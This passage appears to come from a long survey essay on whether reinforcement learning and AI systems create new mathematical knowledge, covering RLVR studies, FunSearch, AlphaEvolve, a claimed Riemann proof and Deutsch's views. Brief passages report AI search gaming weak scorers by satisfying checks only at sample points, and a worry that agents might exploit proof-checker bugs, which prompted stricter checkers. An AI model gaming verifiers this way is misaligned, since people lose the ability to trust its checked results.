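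Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems the models could solve. One base model had correctly answered 25 such problems from a set of school arithmetic questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. They also found that a base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR stays within the abilities of the base model.

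A made-up example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. The trained model has a 90% chance on the first and no chance on the second.

| Model | p, first problem | p, second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 92.4% |
| Trained | 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model is 45 times as good as the base model. The base model overtakes it at the 69th attempt and will probably have solved both problems by the 256th.

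The crossing reflects a real loss, because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem. The base model could already produce a right answer to the first problem, so training did not create that answer from nothing.

But a high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. In 256 attempts at the first problem, the base model produces two or three right answers and more than 250 wrong ones. Someone who can't check them may not know which to believe, whereas the trained model's first answer is right nine times out of ten. By Dembski and Marks's measure, training has added log₂(0.9/0.01), or about 6.5 bits, on this problem. If knowing an answer means being able to give it when asked, the trained model knows something the base model did not.

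A claim that a solution is "already in the base model" also has to specify a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore focuses on what a model can reach in practice. It defines *elicitation* as making a reachable behaviour more likely, and *creation* as changing what is reachable. By that standard, raising a solution's chance from one in a trillion to one in ten is creation, although its probability was never zero.

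Even many attempts may not reveal everything a base model could produce. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked a version of ChatGPT-4o for the names of theorems 30,000 times. It named 702 different real theorems, and they estimated that it could name about 1,189, based on how many of the 702 appeared only once or twice.

### New solutions and lost ones

An average can also hide gains. If training enables a model to solve ten new problems but leaves it unable to solve twenty others, its pass@256 falls.

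ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, was an early reply to Yue and colleagues. Its researchers argued that the usual training was too short. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it could then solve some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and followed them through ordinary training. The model became able to solve some of them, mostly early on, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training continued. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

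A few of the apparent gains could be luck. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, it will probably fail 256 times, but an unchanged model has about a 23% chance of succeeding in the next 256 attempts. A second experiment is better evidence. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They used rewards of −1 and 1 without subtracting the group average, so even a group of failures had an effect, which was to make those wrong attempts less likely. (Popper would presumably have been pleased that a model could improve by having its guesses refuted.)

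*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains why training loses solutions. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, so the problem usually provides no signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters, and the model may lose the rare solution before the checker has rewarded it often enough. Zhou found the losses mainly on problems the model rarely solved. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on these problems improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k, compared with ordinary training.

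So the losses seem to come largely from how people run the training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a good explanation of how rewarding solutions that a model already finds could lead to ones that it practically never finds. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, that chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

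The effect is far larger for longer problems. On a twenty-step problem, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time has about a one in 29 billion chance of getting them all right, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance. The base model would not have found the solution in any practical number of attempts, even though training only made the model better at steps it could already do.

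Wang and colleagues tested this with made-up systems of algebra. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems that needed two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterward, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. But performance on some single operations got worse, particularly in the Llama and Gemma models.

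Results also depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. When the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, RLVR mainly improved pass@1, probably because there was less left to discover.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training. In each, a teacher model wrote solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of the student's ability, and RLVR followed. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The student clearly improved, but some of the new ideas came from the teacher, so the regress of generators continues there.

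By contrast, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a small model at 13 points during its training on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its reasoning and measured how well those mistakes could be detected from its internal activity. Their detectability hardly changed during training, while the model's success on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They conclude that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it reasoned.

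Their measurements support the narrower claim that this training did not improve the model's internal signs of arithmetic mistakes. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the knowledge was already there. But a high starting figure is weak evidence about the problems the model could solve only after training. The rise amounts to three more of their 128 problems, too few to show whether the model already had the knowledge to solve them.

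Most of this work used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and the training was often fairly short. It shows that RLVR can produce new abilities, but ordinary versions often lose more solutions than they gain. Yue and colleagues were right about the usual result, but that result isn't a limit on the method.

### What an outside test changes

A model that learns from its own untested output tends to get worse. The computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse* in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and the rarer features of the original text gradually disappeared.

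Random sampling alone can cause this. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes, a sample of 1,000 sentences will miss it about 37% of the time. A new model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output. Biologists call a similar process drift, in which variants in a small population spread or disappear by chance rather than because of how well they work.

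A checker outside the model changes what the next model learns by selecting which attempts to train it on. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts will contain about ten right answers. Training on all 1,000 leaves the success rate at roughly 1%, while training only on the ten that pass the check pushes it up towards 100%.

A selector isn't enough if the model supplies it. *On the Evolution of Language Models without Labels* discusses methods that reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with its own other answers. These methods make the model overconfident, reduce the variety of its answers and lower its chance of success when given many attempts. A kind of vote worked well in the chess experiment because voting cancels out varied mistakes, but a model that keeps training on its own votes loses that variety.

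An outside test cannot recover a solution that the model has stopped producing in its attempts. And if the test checks only the final answer, it will reward bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck.

### From evolution to a model's guesses

*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that RLVR is a genuine case of Campbell's blind variation and selective retention. It therefore credits the resulting knowledge to the system, not to the many people who wrote the training text. Earlier writers had mostly described a model's new results as recombinations of that text, or as a return to the most typical answers.

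To judge this, it helps to follow one guess back to its sources. Suppose someone asks a model to factor 9,991, and it notices that this is 100² − 3², which equals (100 − 3) × (100 + 3), or 97 × 103. The tendency to look for a difference of two squares has a long history:

- Natural selection gave people a rough sense of quantity and the ability to learn from one another.
- Over many centuries, people tried different ways of writing numbers and doing algebra, and kept the ones that worked.
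- Teachers and publishers copied the rule for the difference of two squares into a great many textbooks.
- Gradient descent turned the pattern in those books into a bias of the base model.
- RLVR strengthened the bias whenever it led to an answer that passed the check.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* separates the evolution of the mechanisms people think with from the evolution of their theories. The first item on the list concerns mechanisms, and the next two concern theories. Evidence for one kind of evolution isn't automatically evidence for the other.

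Gradient descent belongs on the list even though it is not strictly selection, because it passes on a bias that selection helped form, much as a textbook does. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then adds a new round of selection, with trials that no person made.

The ICML paper is right about what this last round contributes. If the same rule leads a model to the factors of a number that nobody has factored before, the textbooks did not supply those factors, just as Kekulé's teachers did not supply the benzene ring.

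Giving all the credit to the system is less convincing. Without the text, the model would almost never produce an attempt that passed, so RLVR would have almost nothing to reward. Without the checker, training would not favor right attempts over wrong ones. As with Lenat and Eurisko, removing either contribution would lose the result, so this test doesn't show how to divide the credit. The people who wrote the training text supplied most of the bias and the people who wrote the checker supplied the standard, but the search found an answer that neither group had.

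## What have machines discovered by late 2026, and what did people supply?

In the card game Set, every card has four features, such as colour and number of shapes, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards make a set if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The deck has 81 cards, and a player can lay out at most 20 of them without making a set. Mathematicians call a collection of cards that contains no set a *cap set*, and ask how large it can get when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 possible cards. The largest known cap set had 496 cards until 2023, when a program called FunSearch found one with 512.

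### A language model joined to a scorer

Google DeepMind built FunSearch from a language model that writes code and a scorer that runs it. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, wrote most of the cap-set program themselves. It goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each card unless it would complete a set with two cards already kept. They left the model one function to write, the one that decides each card's priority. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

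1. It picks two stored versions of the function, favouring high scores, and shows them to the model with the worse one first.
2. The model writes a new version that continues the series.
3. The scorer runs the program with the new version and counts the cards it keeps.
4. If the program ran properly, FunSearch stores the new version with its score.

Here the generator, selector and retention are separate pieces of software. The program can't return an invalid cap set, whatever the model writes, because the part that people wrote rejects any card that would complete a set. People also supplied the question, the count and the code from which the model learned what sensible code looks like, but none of them had a cap set of size 512.

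People contributed again afterwards. In a related search, the researchers read one of the winning functions and noticed that it relied on a symmetry. They limited the next search to symmetric answers and got a better result.

AlphaEvolve, the successor that DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system needs thousands of samples from the model, where FunSearch used millions. The system's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

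The same paper describes tests that removed or limited parts of the system on two problems, matrix multiplication and how many equal balls can touch a central one. In one test, the model always started from the original program, so it could not build on earlier successes. Other tests used only a small language model, left background information out of the prompt, stopped the system from improving its own prompts, or let it change only one part of the program. Each change made the results worse. The full system's results therefore depended on both a strong model and the ability to build on earlier successes.

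That last finding differs from FunSearch's. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced their model with an open one called StarCoder and concluded that the choice of model mattered little, as long as it was trained on enough code. Perhaps a better model has little advantage when it only has to write one short function.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives people more of the credit. It compares elaborate systems of this kind with much simpler ways of sampling programs from a model, and the simple ones do about as well or better. For mathematical bounds, the results depended most on how experts had set up the space of possible answers and what they had put in the prompt. This is compatible with AlphaEvolve's tests, because removing a part from a finished system can hurt it even if a simpler system designed without that part would have worked just as well.

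Researchers can't remove the scorer in the same way, because the system would have nothing to search for, but the results depend heavily on the scorer's quality. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. When a scorer checked a condition only at sample points, the system sometimes found answers that met the condition at those points but violated it elsewhere. The researchers had to write stricter scorers, and also found that expert advice in the prompt often improved the results.

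### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If he was right, the prime numbers stay very close to their expected frequency. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate gives about 78,628. If the conjecture is true, the estimate is never off by more than about 550 at that size.

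On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that it also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

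*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note by Alpöge that makes it fairly clear who did what. The starting point was a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. To put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero many times over at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 50 times over at each point, there can be no more than 20 points.

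Repeated zeros are easy to define for polynomials, because a zero is repeated when the derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative in this sense. Alpöge had found a simple setting in which two different ideas overcame this difficulty, and he steered the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, it proposed a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge wrote that by the end "Claude far outpaced me".

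So a person chose the direction, and a machine had what seems to have been the decisive idea. Both relied on a great deal of earlier work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Machines did some of the earlier work too. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on November 16.

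The search was blind in the weak sense, since nobody, including the machine, seems to have known in advance that it would work. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), professional forecasters had recently given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven such problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of such a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05%.

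Lean was the selector. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the hypothesis's statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

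Many checkers were needed because a strong generator may find a flaw in the selector before it finds an answer. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people began to wonder whether an agent asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to, but wrote a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Volunteers used this checker on Alpöge's code.

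### An attempt with almost no guidance

A few months earlier, another version of Claude had worked on the same hypothesis with hardly any help. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem. He left the mathematical choices to the model and mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work.

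Claude improved the known lower limit on the proportion of zeros that lie on Riemann's line, but it did not prove the hypothesis. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions, just as 100% of whole numbers are non-squares even though there are infinitely many squares. The November proof began from Stepanov's idea instead.

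Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judges that the November proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide. That is probably right about this proof, but comparing the two attempts can't establish it. The second attempt had a newer starting point and far more time, so it doesn't show what an unguided model would have done in November.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI provided better evidence about unguided work on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI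 progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the results in computer science and related fields. One manuscript shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Another reduces the work needed to multiply large matrices. Doubling a matrix's size multiplies that work by 8 with the school method and by about 5.2 with the best earlier method. The manuscript lowers the factor to at most 2^(9/4), or about 4.8.

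For these results, people supplied the problem and the accumulated mathematics, but usually no guidance along the way. They also chose the 4,000 questions, which were open, precise and worth answering. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of those questions. That figure makes the release much easier to assess than OpenAI's previous one. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

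The manuscripts were released faster than they could be checked. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the 722 as verified in Lean on October 8, or 22%. By November 12, about 45% had Lean code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. In its notes on the collection, which Fortnow quotes, OpenAI warned that some results without Lean code "could have issues".

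A manuscript can be wrong even if it comes with Lean code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's solution to another Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. When a model translates an argument into Lean, it can repair a faulty step or take a different route, and Lean checks only the translated version. The theorem is then true, but the manuscript may still contain a mistake.

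### Class groups, curves and signatures

On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can sometimes be factored in more than one way. If we allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, for integers a and b, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down. A *class group* measures how far a system is from having unique factorization. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group appears. For example, they predicted that in one large family of systems, the size of the group would be divisible by 3 about 44% of the time.

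According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. A computer checked the main theorems. Pagano was unusually well qualified to guide the agents because he had earlier settled a closely related conjecture with Peter Koymans. The division of labour looks much like that of the Riemann proof, with an expert choosing the approach and machines carrying out most of it.

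People had long since supplied the method for finding elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and the aim is to find solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, which gives another solution, and repeating the construction gives infinitely many. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions it has, which is 1 for this curve.

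Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, published by Quanta Magazine in November, traces their technique to 2006 work by the American mathematician Noam Elkies. Roughly speaking, Elkies started from families of curves that all have many independent solutions and looked for members with a few extra. The search spaces are enormous, but a computer can quickly check a claimed record by putting the solutions into the equation and testing that they are independent. The searches found curves nobody had known by using a twenty-year-old idea of where to look, and in that respect the curves resemble the pi formula of 1995.

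The cryptographic result is different because no theorem-prover checked it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Experts had examined it for two years, but nobody had put it into use. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a scheme that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, leaves 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 quintillion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

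The researcher contributed partly by repeatedly raising the standard. Willison quotes a prompt that read "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The most convincing check came from HAWK's designers, who had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack. They withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com later reported.

### Who supplied what

| Result | Who posed the question | Who supplied the method | What generated candidates | What checked them |
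|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 | Mathematicians | People wrote all but one function | A language model | A program that counts cards |
| Limit on zeta zeros | Sumner named the hypothesis, Claude chose the target | Claude | Claude and about 60 copies | Numerical tests, copies refereeing one another |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge chose the direction, Claude suggested the chain | Mostly Claude | Lean and independent checkers |
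| OpenAI's manuscripts | Mostly mathematicians, with OpenAI choosing the list | Mostly the model | The model, usually from one prompt | Lean for about 45% by November, readers for the rest |
| Cohen–Lenstra case | Cohen and Lenstra | Pagano and the agents | A team of agents | A computer, for the main theorems |
| Curves of rank 32 | Mathematicians | Elkies | AI-assisted searches | Arithmetic on the solutions |
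| Attack on HAWK | Anthropic | The model, with one researcher | The model | Cryptographers, including HAWK's designers |

The method column varies most. Elkies supplied nearly all of the method for the curves, while OpenAI's single prompts contained almost none. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people always provide the clever part.

The names on the papers don't help much to divide the credit between machines and people. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI signs its results with the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and DeepMind still lists its researchers. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, holds that credit belongs only to people. But the British mathematician Tim Gowers said that the model behind an earlier OpenAI result had "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", and that no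 human should get credit for the solution. Both points seem right, and they apply to most of the results in the table.

In almost every row, though, people had posed the question. The partial exception is the limit on zeta zeros, where Claude chose a target it could reach, but mathematicians had already been improving that limit for decades.

### Proposing conjectures worth proving

Some current systems propose their own statements. TxGraffiti, developed by the American mathematician Randy Davila, proposes inequalities about graphs in much the same way as Fajtlowicz's Graffiti. One of its conjectures is that if every point in a graph has the same number of lines, the independence number is at most the size of the largest set of lines with no shared endpoints.

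The conjecture is true, and the proof is short. In a group of points with no two joined, any k points have rk lines in total, all leading outside the group. Each outside point can receive at most r of these lines, so the lines reach at least k outside points. By a theorem of Philip Hall's, every point in the group can then be paired with a different neighbour outside it, and the lines joining these pairs are the ones required.

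Davila and colleagues Yair Caro and Ryan Pepper proved this conjecture and published it with other results it led to. So mathematicians judged TxGraffiti's proposals in the ordinary way, by deciding which ones deserved their time, which is a good but slow test.

Other systems have a machine judge the conjectures. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trains one language model in two roles, a conjecturer that writes new statements in Lean and a prover that tries to prove them. It rewards the conjecturer for statements that the prover proves only occasionally, because a statement it always proves is too easy and one it never proves may be false. After training on its own conjectures, the model proved 28.5% of a standard collection of problems, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method.

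*LeanConjecturer* (2025) uses a simpler filter. It produced 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of existing mathematics and kept the 3,776 that were well formed and that one of Lean's automatic proof tools could not settle immediately.

Both tests measure difficulty, which is a poor guide to importance. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand is tedious, but the result would not be an important theorem. STP's conjectures were still valuable as exercises, because they made the prover better at problems people had posed.

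*Discovering Mathematical Concepts Through a Multi-Agent System* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a machine can tell what is interesting. The system poses conjectures about solid shapes, tries to prove them and uses the failures to decide what to look at next. This process is modelled on the history of Euler's formula, in which a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0 because it has a hole. Mathematicians who tried to explain such exceptions arrived at *homology*, a way of counting holes. The system also arrived at homology, starting from data on shapes and knowledge of linear algebra. The researchers then tested versions with parts of the process removed, and the full process worked best.

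The standard here was a concept mathematicians already valued. Rediscovery shows that a system can find something important without being told what it is. But the designers knew which concept they hoped for when they chose the shapes and background knowledge, as Lenat did with AM. Rediscovery can't show whether the system would recognise an important idea that nobody has had.

### Where no automatic check exists

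Judging a research proposal is harder still, because no program can score it and the real test is to carry it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked language models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and compared the answers with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree with the experts 77% of the time.

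With only 92 pairs, coin tosses would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. So the best model's result is only just distinguishable from guessing, while the human estimate is well above chance.

The gap matters a lot when a search depends on such judgments. Suppose a laboratory picks one of 16 proposals by a knockout tournament, with a judge that is equally accurate in every match. The best proposal must win four matches, so its chance of being picked is 6% if the judge guesses at random, 13% if the judge is right in 60% of matches, and 35% if the judge is right in 77%. Asking the same model many times and taking a vote won't help much, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

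Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, though that may be bad luck, given the number of pairs. The rerun gives no sign that the rapid progress in mathematics had carried over to this kind of judgment.

The models match the experts' labels only half the time, probably because they lack a bias that experienced researchers have, perhaps from years of watching proposals succeed and fail. The labels are opinions, so a model with better taste than the experts could be right to disagree on a few pairs. But if a model were always right and still matched only half the labels, the experts would be no better than chance.

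## Can a machine's discoveries exceed human understanding?

A test that scores models against experts' labels can never show that a model is better than the experts. A proof checker has no such ceiling, and by November 2026 machines had used one to establish results that no expert had reached. Some people conclude that machines are leaving human understanding behind. But a machine can go beyond people in three different ways:

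- It finds something that people had not found.
- It finds something that people cannot check.
- It finds something that people could never understand, however long they tried.

The pi formula of 1995 was new, but any calculus student can follow the proof. The factors of Jevons's number are hard to find but easy to check. So a machine can be far better than people at finding answers even though people can check every answer it gives.

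Understanding a claim is also different from being able to check it. If a machine generated the conjecture that White can always win at chess, any beginner would understand it, but nobody could check it by working through the roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Conversely, computers have checked Broadhurst's polynomial of degree 120, but probably nobody understands it as a whole.

### Universal explainers

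Deutsch thinks that no machine will ever find something people could never understand. He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that they can understand anything that any other being can. When Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, asked him in 2022 why machines would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time and memory, a human brain can run any program that any other computer can run.
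2. So a machine's hardware can be better than a brain only in speed and memory.
3. People can add speed and memory to their own thinking, using the same technology as the machine.
4. So there is no explanation that a machine could understand and people could not.

The British astronomer Martin Rees thinks some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if such ideas needed a special piece of brain, that piece would work by passing signals to the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, he argues, so a person fitted with the device could have the ideas.

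In a dialogue that Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he also said that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything a person can, "can't possibly exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine". An ordinary laptop already has those abilities, apart from its limited memory.

The weak point is the step to line 4, because a person can run a program without understanding what it does. With enough time, someone could do every multiplication in AlphaZero's network by hand and arrive at its move without any idea why the move was good. Deutsch's online critics often make this point. Deutsch doesn't equate computing with understanding, so he needs the further claim that people can always turn such a calculation into an explanation they understand.

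People have managed to learn every major scientific theory proposed so far, which supports Deutsch's view, but the sample is biased because people also proposed those theories. A critic cannot produce a counterexample either, because nobody can describe an idea that people are unable to think of. Deutsch admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his related view that all interesting problems are soluble. He thinks that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why.

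At least part of the explanation is mathematical. Using a method developed by the logician Kurt Gödel, one can write a mathematical statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had such a proof, it would be false, so a system of axioms that proves only true statements contains no such proof. The statement is therefore true. The system can prove it by checking every string shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but no one could ever read the proof.

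That looks like a truth whose proof is out of reach, but the last few sentences give a good reason to believe it. They are short because they reason about the axioms from outside. Deutsch could fairly say that a new idea can bring an impossibly long proof within reach, but he can't promise that such an idea exists for every long proof, or that people will find it in time for it to be useful.

### Differences in speed, memory and time

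Patel doubted that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains as easily as line 3 suggests. He also asked whether everyone can understand what the cleverest people can. He said that more than a fifth of American adults are at the lowest level of a literacy survey and can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could learn quantum computing.

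Deutsch said that anyone without brain damage could understand a machine's discoveries, but might have a great deal to learn first, like an immigrant who has to learn a new language and culture. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart get similar scores on intelligence tests, which suggests that people differ in the hardware of their brains. Deutsch answered that families might treat such twins alike because of some trait nobody has measured, but he had no evidence of such a trait.

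The cause of the difference matters less here than its effect. A person who could in principle learn quantum computing, but never does, cannot check the design of a quantum computer.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) generalizes this point, arguing that Deutsch confuses what an ideal explainer could do with how real ones perform. General-purpose computers are all universal in his sense, but they differ in speed and memory, so they are not equally capable. Some of his online critics say more bluntly that a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind.

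Suppose a machine thinks exactly as people do, but 1,000 times faster, so that it gets through a century of thought in about five weeks. A defender of Deutsch can say that this is no stranger than having 1,000 people work on a problem, but people cannot divide up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Anyone who wants to check the machine's century of thought may also need decades. People could therefore be hopelessly behind the machine even if they could understand everything it discovered.

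A machine's speed helps more in some fields than in others. The psychologist Steven Pinker told Walker that a machine can learn whether a treatment works only as fast as people can run the clinical trials, and Deutsch agreed that experiments take time "no matter how fast it thinks". If they are right, people should find it easiest to keep up with machines in fields like medicine, and hardest in mathematics and software, where a machine can test most of its ideas without waiting.

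### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Experiments can partly answer whether people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people lacked, and to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

They began with the lines of play that AlphaZero considers before it moves. For a given position, they took the line it preferred and a worse one, and recorded the network's internal activity after each move as a list of numbers. Call these lists z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one, after t moves. They then looked for the list v with the smallest total size for which

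v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Such a v picks out something that is more strongly present all the way through the better plan. Keeping it small makes most of its entries zero, which removes irrelevant detail. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.)

Many candidates found this way were useless or already familiar. To test whether an idea could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The remaining ideas were quick to learn. A small set of examples brought the earlier version to a level that would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

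To test for novelty, the researchers measured how well they could reconstruct each idea from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games. They kept an idea only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions without verbal explanation, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

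| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
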